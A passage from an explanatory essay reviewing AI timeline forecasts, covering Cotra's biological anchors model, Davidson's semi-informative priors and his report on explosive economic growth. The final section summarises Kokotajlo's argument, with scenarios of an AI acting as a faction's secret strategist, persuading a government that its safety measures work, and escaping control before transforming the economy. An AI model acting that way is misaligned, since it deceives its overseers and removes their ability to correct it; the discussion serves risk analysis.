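| 2040 | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ |

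In 2045 the largest run is still slightly too small, and the two lines cross a few months later. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, there is an even chance at that point that somebody can afford a transformative model. Cotra's actual curves flatten gradually instead of stopping at a limit, so her spreadsheet would give a somewhat later date.

Now let the requirement halve every year instead of every two. It reaches its floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2030 instead of 2040, and the crossing date doesn't move at all, because chips and budgets still take until 2045 to catch up. The faster rate helps only if the floor goes too:

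| Requirement halves every | Crossing with the thousandfold limit | Crossing without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2045 | 2043 |
| 16 months | 2045 | 2039 |
| 1 year | 2045 | 2036 |

Without the limit, the 16-month rate from the image-recognition study brings the date forward by about four years, and a one-year rate brings it forward by more than six. Cotra told Filan that her overall results depended more on the rates of progress than on the limits. That can be true of the whole model, because its curves level off gradually and the anchors that require less compute are reached earlier. For this anchor's median, however, the limit cancels out any improvement in the rate, and it was chosen with almost no evidence.

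When Cotra removed all algorithmic progress from the full model during the interview, the estimated chance of TAI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 fell from nearly 80% to 60%.

### Smooth inputs and a sudden threshold

The model therefore firmly assumes that its inputs change continuously, with prices, spending and algorithmic progress following smooth curves that flatten later in the century. Cotra also considered breakthroughs, which she defined as progress that turns an "impossible" training problem into a "broadly feasible" one. She represented them by lowering the chance that no anchor is enough from 10% to 3% by 2100. This has little effect. Keeping the chance at 10% lowers the forecast for 2100 to about 70% and hardly changes earlier years.

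A breakthrough could also make one of the anchors that require less computation much more plausible. For example, the weight on the lifetime anchor could rise from 5% in 2020 to 50% in 2080. Cotra mentioned this option to Filan but left it out of the model, partly because she would have had to invent a smooth path for the weights. She thought breakthroughs might bring TAI forward but weren't necessary for it. The model is of little use to someone who thinks they are necessary, because it assumes that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough.

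The report's model includes no feedback from AI progress. Chips get cheaper at the same rate whether or not AI helps to design them, and the economy, which limits spending, grows at 3% a year throughout. This fits poorly with gradual progress. If AI systems were steadily approaching the point at which they multiply economic growth by ten, the ones just short of it would already be speeding up research and attracting more money, so the inputs would depart from their trends before that point. The trends would be most likely to hold until then if AI had little effect beforehand, in which case transformative AI would arrive fairly suddenly.

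The model doesn't specify whether AI capabilities increase continuously. It divides training runs into those with enough computation and those without. Suppose a training run first has enough in 2050. AI might have raised economic growth to 5%, then 10%, then 20% during the 2040s, or it might have remained a minor tool until that run succeeded. Both histories fit the forecast equally well, because the training formula relates a network's size to the number of attempts it needs and doesn't describe what a half-trained or half-sized network can do.

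In the video-game example, Cotra finds it plausible that networks much smaller than a mouse's brain can't learn to learn complex new behaviours at all. If so, the ability might appear quite abruptly as networks grow, even though their budgets rise smoothly.

Cotra described the crossing date, when the computation becomes affordable, as "the proxy for when transformative AI would occur". TAI could come earlier if several specialised systems transformed the economy before any single model could, or later if developers lacked the data or simulated environments for training. By her definition, researchers with enough computation might still need two to five years to work out how to use it.

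Filan also raised the possibility that a large enough training run might take decades. Cotra thought developers could often shorten it by processing many examples at the same time, but she was unsure whether this would work for the longest horizons.

Filan also asked whether the analysis implied anything about takeoff speeds. "Not super directly," Cotra replied, adding that "it doesn't specifically say anything about takeoff". She expected takeoff to be gradual to some extent, and thought that an even chance of TAI by 2050 made impressive advances likely in the 2030s and 2040s. But she presented this as her own belief, and it does not come from any calculation in the report.

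### Why readers saw gradual progress in it

The report's main result is a smooth curve showing the probability of TAI by a given year, which rises from 10% in 2031 to 50% in 2052. The curve is smooth because Cotra was unsure how much computation TAI needs, and it does not imply that progress itself will be smooth. Similarly, the probability that a woman has had her first child rises smoothly with age, although each first birth happens on a single day.

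Other parts of the report support gradual progress, though the calculation doesn't include them. Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate over 5% of the work people were doing in 2020, or make it much more efficient. Her examples include customer service, routine programming, scheduling, and repetitive factory work such as tying knots and folding. Developers may build such models first, which is a reasonable argument for impact continuity, but the argument depends on which jobs need long horizons, and Cotra was very uncertain about that.

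The report also grew out of discussions with Christiano, whose argument for slow takeoff was already well known, and with Dario Amodei. Cotra warned readers not to take it as representing either man's views. Some readers probably connected it with Christiano's anyway, since both assume that developers improve AI step by step.

The report's prominence mattered too, because people who adopted its framework for the dates also adopted its smooth inputs. A commenter on Cotra's forum post compared the framework to climate models and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky described it as the forecast he found most informative, though he considered its many uncertain estimates a weakness.

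Karnofsky valued the method more narrowly, for limiting the range of plausible dates, as the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. Epoch AI similarly suggests that readers could treat the date as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to TAI. Such a bound is compatible with a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky, who expects one, rejected the whole method in 2021, and Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made.

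Continuity enters the calculation in one place, the weights. Cotra marked down the lifetime anchor partly because it would mean growth jumping straight from about 3% to 30% a year, whereas technological progress "tends to be broadly continuous", though she acknowledged exceptions. The spending forecast probably relies on the same expectation, since it assumes that companies already believe they have a good chance of building something extraordinary, and they would be unlikely to believe this unless earlier systems had impressed them.

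Cotra used her expectation of gradual progress to reach the 2050 median, so citing that median as evidence of gradual progress is circular. She told Filan that her dates would have been at least about five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had expected sudden progress and trusted markets less.

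## Davidson's March 2021 priors on when AGI arrives

Cotra's dates depend on an estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs. In his first report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson works out what a forecaster could conclude without knowing anything about how AI works. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Once a year this person learns how much time, research and computing power people have put into AI, and whether anybody has built AGI. So far nobody has. Davidson's central estimate is that this person should give AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He chose 2036 to make his estimate easier to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast.

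### From Laplace's rule to a forecast

The method begins with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of finding the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

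For AGI, each year from the founding of the field to the end of 2020 is a trial, and all 64 failed. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. Each further failure adds one to the denominator. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

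His remedy is to choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the very first attempt succeeds, instead of accepting one half. Call it 1/m. He keeps one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, and sets the number of virtual failures to m − 1. After n real failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(m + n). The chance that the next k trials all fail is a product that cancels in the same way as before:

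chance of no AGI in the next k trials = (m − 1 + n)/(m − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's preferred value of m is 300. With n = 64 and k = 16, the formula gives a 363/379, or 95.8%, chance of no AGI by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 4.2%, the same figure as in the report. Setting m to 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

The 64 years of failure make surprisingly little difference. They lower the annual chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/364, and a forecaster who ignored them would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5.2% instead of 4.2%. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/m implies an even chance of success within the first m − 1 trials, so someone who starts at 1/300 already expects a long wait and learns little from 64 failures. Those failures alone don't justify an estimate as low as 1.5% by 2036. A sceptic would also have to start at 1/1000, which means believing in 1956 that AGI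 had only an even chance of arriving within about a thousand years.

The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's probability of success. If the initial chance is 1/m, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(m + n/v). Fifty failures lower an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/600 if v is 0.1, which Davidson finds much too pessimistic, but only to 1/105 if v is 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When m is 300, varying v within that range changes the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

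### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability therefore matters most, and nobody can measure it. Davidson looks at four groups of comparable achievements, or *reference classes*, and works out what each suggests:

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; a conservative estimate is 1/300 and an optimistic one 1/50 | Most |
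| Transformative technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. This list leaves out failed projects, so his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success within a century, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. He uses the second class to check for absurd results. If a scientific field's pursuit of AGI were enough to justify a high first-trial probability, the same would be true of many other ambitious technologies, and the method would predict several upheavals every decade.

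The conjectures have the best data, which come from AI Impacts, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated guide, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is the resulting probability of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.

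### Counting research and computation instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial, rather than each calendar year. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs. If he counted each researcher-year as a separate trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, and he thinks nobody should be that confident.

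To set the new first-trial probability, he supposes that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster than that. Peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, or about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half typical years. Scaling both the past failures and the future trials gives n = 160 and k = 40, and the formula gives a probability of 459/499 that AGI does not arrive by 2036. The chance that it does is therefore 8%, close to the report's 7.9%. This is only double the calendar-year forecast because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials.

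The third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anybody has used to develop an AI system. To convert research into computation, Davidson uses the image-recognition study that Cotra used for algorithmic progress. Efficiency in that study doubled about five and a half times over a period in which total AI research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Assuming computing prices fall a hundredfold by 2036, the result is 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Averaging these with variants based on the brain and on evolution raises the central estimate to 15%.

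The final forecast combines the three versions and leaves some probability that AGI is impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
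| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson sets the weights by intuition, then adjusts them for the failure to build AGI by 2020, so a version that gave AGI a high probability by then loses weight. The high estimate also puts most of its weight on versions that start counting around 2000 or later, when a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable to a large project. Those versions count far fewer failures, so they lose less weight.

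Davidson's central 8% is well below Cotra's 18% for the same year, though her forecast is for transformative AI rather than AGI. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Davidson's computation version uses Cotra's draft projections of prices and spending and her estimate for evolution. Any agreement between the reports therefore comes partly from these shared inputs.

### Smooth inputs and a yes-or-no outcome

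Davidson's inputs all grow smoothly: calendar time passes, the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, and computation gets steadily cheaper. But the model treats AGI as either present or absent. In the basic version, AGI could have arrived in 1957, even if no weaker system had come first.

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns only whether AGI has been developed yet. Similarly, a father who hears once a year whether his daughter has finished her doctorate might hear "not yet" five times and then "yes", even though she wrote the thesis a page at a time. Such news is compatible with either gradual progress or a leap, so Davidson's priors don't imply that AGI will arrive suddenly.

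The argument for the researcher-year version even includes a quantity that improves smoothly. It uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ determines whether earlier progress makes later research easier or harder. As long as φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The equation does not specify what a system just below the unknown level needed for AGI could do, which is the question of capability continuity.

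The model also has no variable for economic output, so it has no bearing on impact continuity. It leaves out AI feedback too, because its forecasts of growth in research and computation don't depend on how good AI becomes. Davidson says a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier systems have been promising and profitable. His high spending forecast therefore relies on useful precursors, much as Cotra's did, though the trials in his model don't depend on them.

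Davidson warns that his framework is less useful for projects with clear precursors. Nobody needs it to rule out a large civilisation on Mars next year, because the preparations would be obvious long before. For such projects, it would be better to forecast when the first clear signs might appear. If takeoff is continuous, AGI is probably such a project, and its slightly weaker predecessors are better evidence about when it will arrive than the number of years that have passed without it. The framework is most useful to forecasters who doubt that those predecessors would give a reliable warning.

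### AGI as several achievements

Even as a summary of ignorance, the basic model is obviously flawed because it makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI. Davidson's main extension treats AGI as requiring a set of independent achievements, such as automating driving and automating teaching. Each has its own unknown difficulty, and AGI arrives when the last is complete.

If AGI requires two achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of completing a given one within N years is N/(99 + N), and the chance of completing both is the square of that. Over a century this gives 25%, the same as the basic model with m = 300, but the chance in the first year falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000. The probability of completing both is 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. Given that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.6/84.6, or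 5.4%.

An extra requirement raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.4% because Davidson holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, so lowering the probability in the early years must raise it in later ones. With 100 achievements, the forecast is 6.9%. He also simulated a version in which the steps must be completed in sequence. With ten steps, the annual chance starts much lower than in the basic model and overtakes it after about fifty years.

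AI can partly succeed in these versions, since it could learn to drive long before it could teach, but the forecaster learns only that at least one achievement remains. The number remaining greatly affects the forecast. In an illustration that returns to Laplace's first-trial probability of one half, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three do. The probabilities fall this fast because the model assumes the achievements are independent. Even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000, that would not change the estimated odds for the last three. Davidson considers this unrealistic. Someone who has watched AI pass many tests in a row would reasonably expect the next one to be easier too.

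### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, called the assumption of a constant chance of success "obvious nonsense". The reader argued that early attempts at an invention have almost no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. The reader also thought it made no sense to pick a "first trial" and derive the chances of all later trials from it.

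Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments and could have found a good one early or late. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the last stage in developing electric light, so trial and error describes that stage well but not the whole history. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric bulb in centuries of trying, Humphry Davy made short-lived ones in the early 1800s, and the first patent came about forty years before Edison's bulb.

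Davidson anticipated much of this. A forecaster who thinks AGI was impossible in the early decades can start the count later, but this hardly matters at m = 300. Starting in 2000 gives 4.8% by 2036. The versions with several steps also make early success very unlikely. His most important reply is that nobody has to believe in the trials, because they are a way of generating a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires. He expects any other reasonable distribution with similar inputs to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive.

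This largely answers the complaint about the first trial, because 1/300 can be read as a 25% chance of success within a century of serious effort. The objection about prerequisites remains, because if the chance of success rises sharply once the prerequisites are in place, a forecaster needs to know which ones are still missing, and Davidson deliberately excludes that information.

Davidson lists the exclusion of evidence about how close AGI is among the framework's weaknesses, and says that for some people this evidence will be the most important. Leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high in 2021, since the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. He suggests correcting for this by assuming that AGI will not arrive by 2025, which lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

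A correction of this kind can only lower the forecast. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI reduce the annual chance from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 at the end of 2026, regardless of AI progress in that time. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for readers to adjust using expert surveys, Cotra's report and the state of the technology. He also mentions economic trends, which could raise or lower the forecast. A century and a half of steady American growth is evidence against AGI soon, while models such as Roodman's are evidence for it.

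## Davidson's June 2021 report on explosive economic growth

Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on economic growth, so her 80% chance of TAI by 2100 would have to be wrong if economists could show that GWP will keep growing by about 3% a year until then. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked for a reason to dismiss her estimate on these grounds and didn't find one. He thinks AI that can replace human workers could plausibly push growth above 30% a year, and puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 30%. He argues about what would happen to output once such AI existed, and takes its arrival date from other forecasts.

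### Why growth used to speed up

Growth models explain output by three main inputs: labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and technology. If a country builds a copy of every factory and staffs the copies with new workers, output doubles. It doesn't need new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design. If technology doubles too, output roughly quadruples, so doubling all three inputs more than doubles output.

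These increasing returns make growth accelerate only if higher output raises the inputs. Capital has always worked this way, since people invest part of what they produce. For most of history labour did too, because more food supported more people, whose ideas then increased food production.

Davidson cites a test of this theory by Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, so population may not be the whole explanation.

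The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. The returns to capital and technology alone weren't strong enough to keep growth accelerating, and American income per person has grown steadily at about 1.8% a year for 150 years.

Another possible reason why growth stopped accelerating is that ideas became harder to find. Davidson represents this with a version of the Charles Jones equation from his March report:

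dA/dt = cRA^φ

A now covers all technology, R is the amount of research, c is a constant, and φ has the same role as before. American data from the twentieth century suggest that φ is about −2. At that value, technology keeps growing at the same percentage rate only if research increases eightfold each time technology doubles.

Davidson tried values of φ from 0.5 to −2 in several models. Across that range, growth accelerated only when output could increase the number of workers. He therefore attributes the end of accelerating growth more to the fall in birth rates than to a shortage of ideas, though he thinks it reasonable to be unsure.

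### What AI workers would change

Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces tomorrow that it has robots able to do any human job for less money. Companies could then build workers as they build machines, and higher output would once again mean more labour. K can now stand for all capital, including AI workers in factories and laboratories. Leaving out wear and tear, the economy follows three equations:

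- Y = AK, so output depends on technology and capital, with no separate term for human labour.
- dA/dt = cA^φK, so capital also does the research.
- dK/dt = sY, so a share s of output goes into building more capital.

Suppose φ is −2 and AI workers have already raised growth to 10% a year, with capital growing at 8% and technology at 2%. These equations settle into that four-to-one ratio on their own. The economy then develops as follows:

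| Year | Technology | Capital, including AI workers | Output | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 25 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 20% |
| 33 | 3 | 81 | 243 | 30% |
| 40 | 5 | 625 | 3,125 | 50% |
| 45 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

By year 25, further progress is eight times as hard, but sixteen times as much capital is devoted to it, so technology grows at 4% a year, up from 2% at the start. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would have dropped to 0.25% a year by the time technology had doubled. The equations give infinite output in year 50, which Davidson, like Roodman, treats as a sign that the model stops applying before then.

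The acceleration still happens even if land and natural resources, which nobody can build more of, account for a tenth of production. Growth can also rise a great deal if technology improves at a fixed rate that AI doesn't affect. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, where computers replace workers and double in performance every two years, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%.

Partial automation would have a much weaker effect on growth. In one standard model, capital's share of income would have to exceed 75% before growth accelerated without limit, and it was about 40% when Davidson wrote. Automating research alone might not be enough, because if φ is negative, discoveries become harder faster than extra research can compensate. Davidson's main reply is that automated researchers would work on automating everything else. He also cites estimates of φ between 0.8 and 0.85 for computer hardware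 and machine-learning software, where progress has been much easier to sustain than in the economy as a whole.

### Steady growth, explosion or ignorance

Davidson weighs three views of economic growth over the coming century. In the "standard story", growth stays near its recent rate or slows. In the "explosive growth story", growth resumes its long-run acceleration. In the "ignorance story", nobody understands past changes in growth well enough to rule out another change.

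Most economists hold the first view. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, their average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none of them gave more than a 10% chance to an average above 6%. This counts against explosive growth, though the economists rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 and were shown only twentieth-century data. Their forecasts were also for average growth over the whole period, which would be only about 5% even if growth were 30% a year for one decade and 2% for the other seven.

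The historical case for explosive growth relies on data like Roodman's, but his model already predicts growth of about 7% today. To correct for this, Davidson built a cruder model that starts from the actual recent rate. World growth rates have risen by about 40% on average each time output has doubled, and his model draws future changes at random from these historical ones, giving recent changes more weight. The median date for explosive growth is 2093 in Davidson's model, compared with 2043 in Roodman's, and Davidson's model gives a 15% chance that it never happens.

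Davidson's report finds that steady growth is hard to explain. New technology makes research easier by providing better tools, and harder by using up the easy discoveries. In most models, growth stays constant only if such forces cancel exactly, and Davidson sees no reason why they should. He assigns about 75% probability to a group of models in which steady growth came from a growing number of researchers. Because population growth is slowing, these models predict that income growth will slow too, unless AI makes up for the missing researchers.

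In an appendix he gives his probabilities for growth in GWP per person over the rest of the century:

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, without an explosion | 8% |
| Average growth between 1.5% and 5% | 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% | 40% |

Davidson's figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. He estimates a 45% chance that AI able to do any job a person could do remotely will arrive by 2080, early enough for growth to respond before 2100. He then gives an 80% chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth without AI brings the total to 28%.

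In the main text, Davidson commits only to "more than 10%", and he says that on another day he might have answered 15% or 60%. His estimate of when the AI arrives gives 70% weight to Cotra's framework, so his final figure can't independently support her dates. The new evidence is his estimate of a 60% chance that growth explodes if the AI does arrive.

### The tasks that AI can't do

The most serious economic objection is that a few tasks could hold back everything else. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put the sandwiches together, so sandwiches are made only as fast as that person works. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of the whole economy on this principle in 2017. In their model, automation makes some goods so cheap that they shrink as a share of spending, and growth comes to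 depend on whatever remains difficult.

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. In 2018, for example, one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine, but agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of percent, so even that much progress hardly affects growth. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the economy. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anybody across town faster and might slow everyone down. Research has bottlenecks too. For example, an AI physicist who needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for somebody to build it.

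Davidson answered that AI might need little new infrastructure to make people much richer. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed $1 million worth a year. Raising everyone to that level over 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Jones replied that this was a different problem, because poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skills. That is a plausible partial answer, but it makes the forecast depend on political conditions missing from the growth models.

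Their clearest disagreement was about arithmetic. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase. The answer depends on how far plenty in one task can make up for scarcity in another, which economists measure with a number called ρ. When ρ is negative, every task is essential, and the further it is below zero, the tighter the bottlenecks. If a fraction f of tasks stays with humans and the rest become unlimited, output rises by a factor of:

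- f^(1/ρ) if the displaced workers produce nothing afterwards
- f^((1−ρ)/ρ) if they move to the remaining tasks

The second formula comes from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review by two researchers at Epoch AI that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, which gives his fourfold increase if displaced workers stay idle and an eightfold increase if they move to the remaining tasks. Jones's 50% increase requires that workers stay idle and that ρ is about −1.7. If workers move, output at least doubles however tight the bottleneck, because each remaining task gets twice as many people.

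Davidson's fourfold increase would still not meet the definition of explosive growth behind his 30% estimate. Ten years of growth at 30% multiply output by about fourteen. At that pace, output would quadruple in only about five years, and if automation took twenty years, growth would average about 7%. Explosive growth would continue only if AI kept moving into new kinds of work. Davidson suggested that it might operate robots on building sites or extend human lifespans, which people would pay a great deal for. This is possible, but it assumes that AI would eventually remove the bottlenecks, which is the point in dispute.

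Davidson argued that growth could conceivably rise tenfold to 30%, since it had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones objected that the tenfold figure depends on poorly known ancient growth rates, and that growth has risen by only about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but not a reason to expect it.

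Jones also expected airlines, pilots and other threatened groups to resist such rapid change. Davidson agreed that they could cause significant delays, but argued that if one region allowed full automation, its growth would eventually dominate the world total or push others to follow. By the end of the exchange, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would make people about 250 billion times richer within a century.

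### Epoch's review of the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They cite Davidson as giving a 30% chance of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but his 30% already includes the chance that it doesn't. His estimate assuming it does arrive is 60%.

Their first argument is the same loop of AI workers and ideas, and it relies on the same estimate of how quickly research gets harder, so the two reviews' agreement on this point adds little extra evidence. Their second argument is more independent because it doesn't depend on new technology. If a digital worker as productive as an average American is cheap enough, building more of them is enough to make the economy grow by 30% a year.

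With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and 2023 computing prices, such a worker would cost about $15,000, and a society would have to invest about 20% of its income, an ordinary rate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the cost rises tenfold and the required rate reaches 100%, so explosive growth becomes impossible at those prices. The calculation therefore depends on the same uncertain brain estimate as Cotra's dates. Falling computing prices would lower the required rate, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of rising demand on chip prices.

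They also extend the bottleneck calculation. If humans keep 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold, enough for more than seventeen years of growth at 30%. Partial automation looks much more powerful here than in Jones's example, but the calculation assumes practically unlimited AI labour on the other 90% of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

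Regulation could delay explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent it. Britain tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smuggling defeated the policy, which was repealed in the 1840s. They expect control of AI to be real but incomplete, like control of nuclear weapons. The comparison with smuggled machinery may overstate the prospects for growth, since a government that restricts AI at home can slow its own economy even if it can't stop other countries from using AI.

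### A smooth ramp after a sudden arrival

In Davidson's example of the Google robots, AI abilities jump overnight, but output doesn't, because companies still have to build the robots and the robots still have to do the research. The economy in the table above would follow the same smooth curve whether its AI workers had developed over thirty years or appeared the day before year 0. Its growth is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling ends in about year 23 and the first one-year doubling begins in about year 42. The growth models assume input continuity for capital but not capability continuity. A smooth rise in output is therefore no evidence that AI developed smoothly.

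In some of the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% after AI workers arrive, though he thinks a few years is more likely. Another type of model produces a smooth curve because it assumes that AI takes over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year. If a single system could suddenly do most of those tasks, growth would rise much faster, limited mainly by how quickly companies could install it.

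Unlike the three earlier reports, this one includes a feedback loop in which AI workers raise output, which pays for more AI workers and more research. But the loop begins only once AI workers exist. Davidson takes their arrival date from forecasts that leave out any speed-up from earlier systems, so the models cover the period after the most important advance but not the period leading up to it.

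Impact continuity matters most in Davidson's discussion of whether explosive growth would come with warning. He agrees with critics that some part of the economy should start growing unusually fast before the whole does, as manufacturing did before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for such signs in American data. Five showed no movement towards an explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson lowers his probability of explosive growth before 2040 in response, but hardly changes it for later decades. He is unsure how much warning to expect, and suggests that the rapid growth of the machine-learning industry might be an early sign.

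### Losing control before growth moves

AI might become dangerous before it affects economic output. Six months before Davidson's report, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, was objecting to Cotra's definition of TAI, Christiano's test and the use of Roodman's model to predict when TAI will arrive.

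AI speeds up growth only after some delay, and the abilities that speed up growth may differ from those that let AI take control. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Transforming the economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, while an AI seeking control might only have to persuade a government that its safety measures work and that the critics are paranoid. Kokotajlo also notes that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, long before world growth took off around 1850, though he warns against relying heavily on this precedent.

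He therefore rejects output as a measure of takeoff too. In one of his scenarios, slow adoption holds back growth until far more powerful systems exist, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test even though people had years of warning. In another, a government suddenly trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon escapes control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the takeoff counts as slow.

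Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by whether people see smaller failures first, whether many groups have advanced AI, and whether the public is worried. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety, but much harder to measure. Davidson later moved away from output as well. His main measure in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

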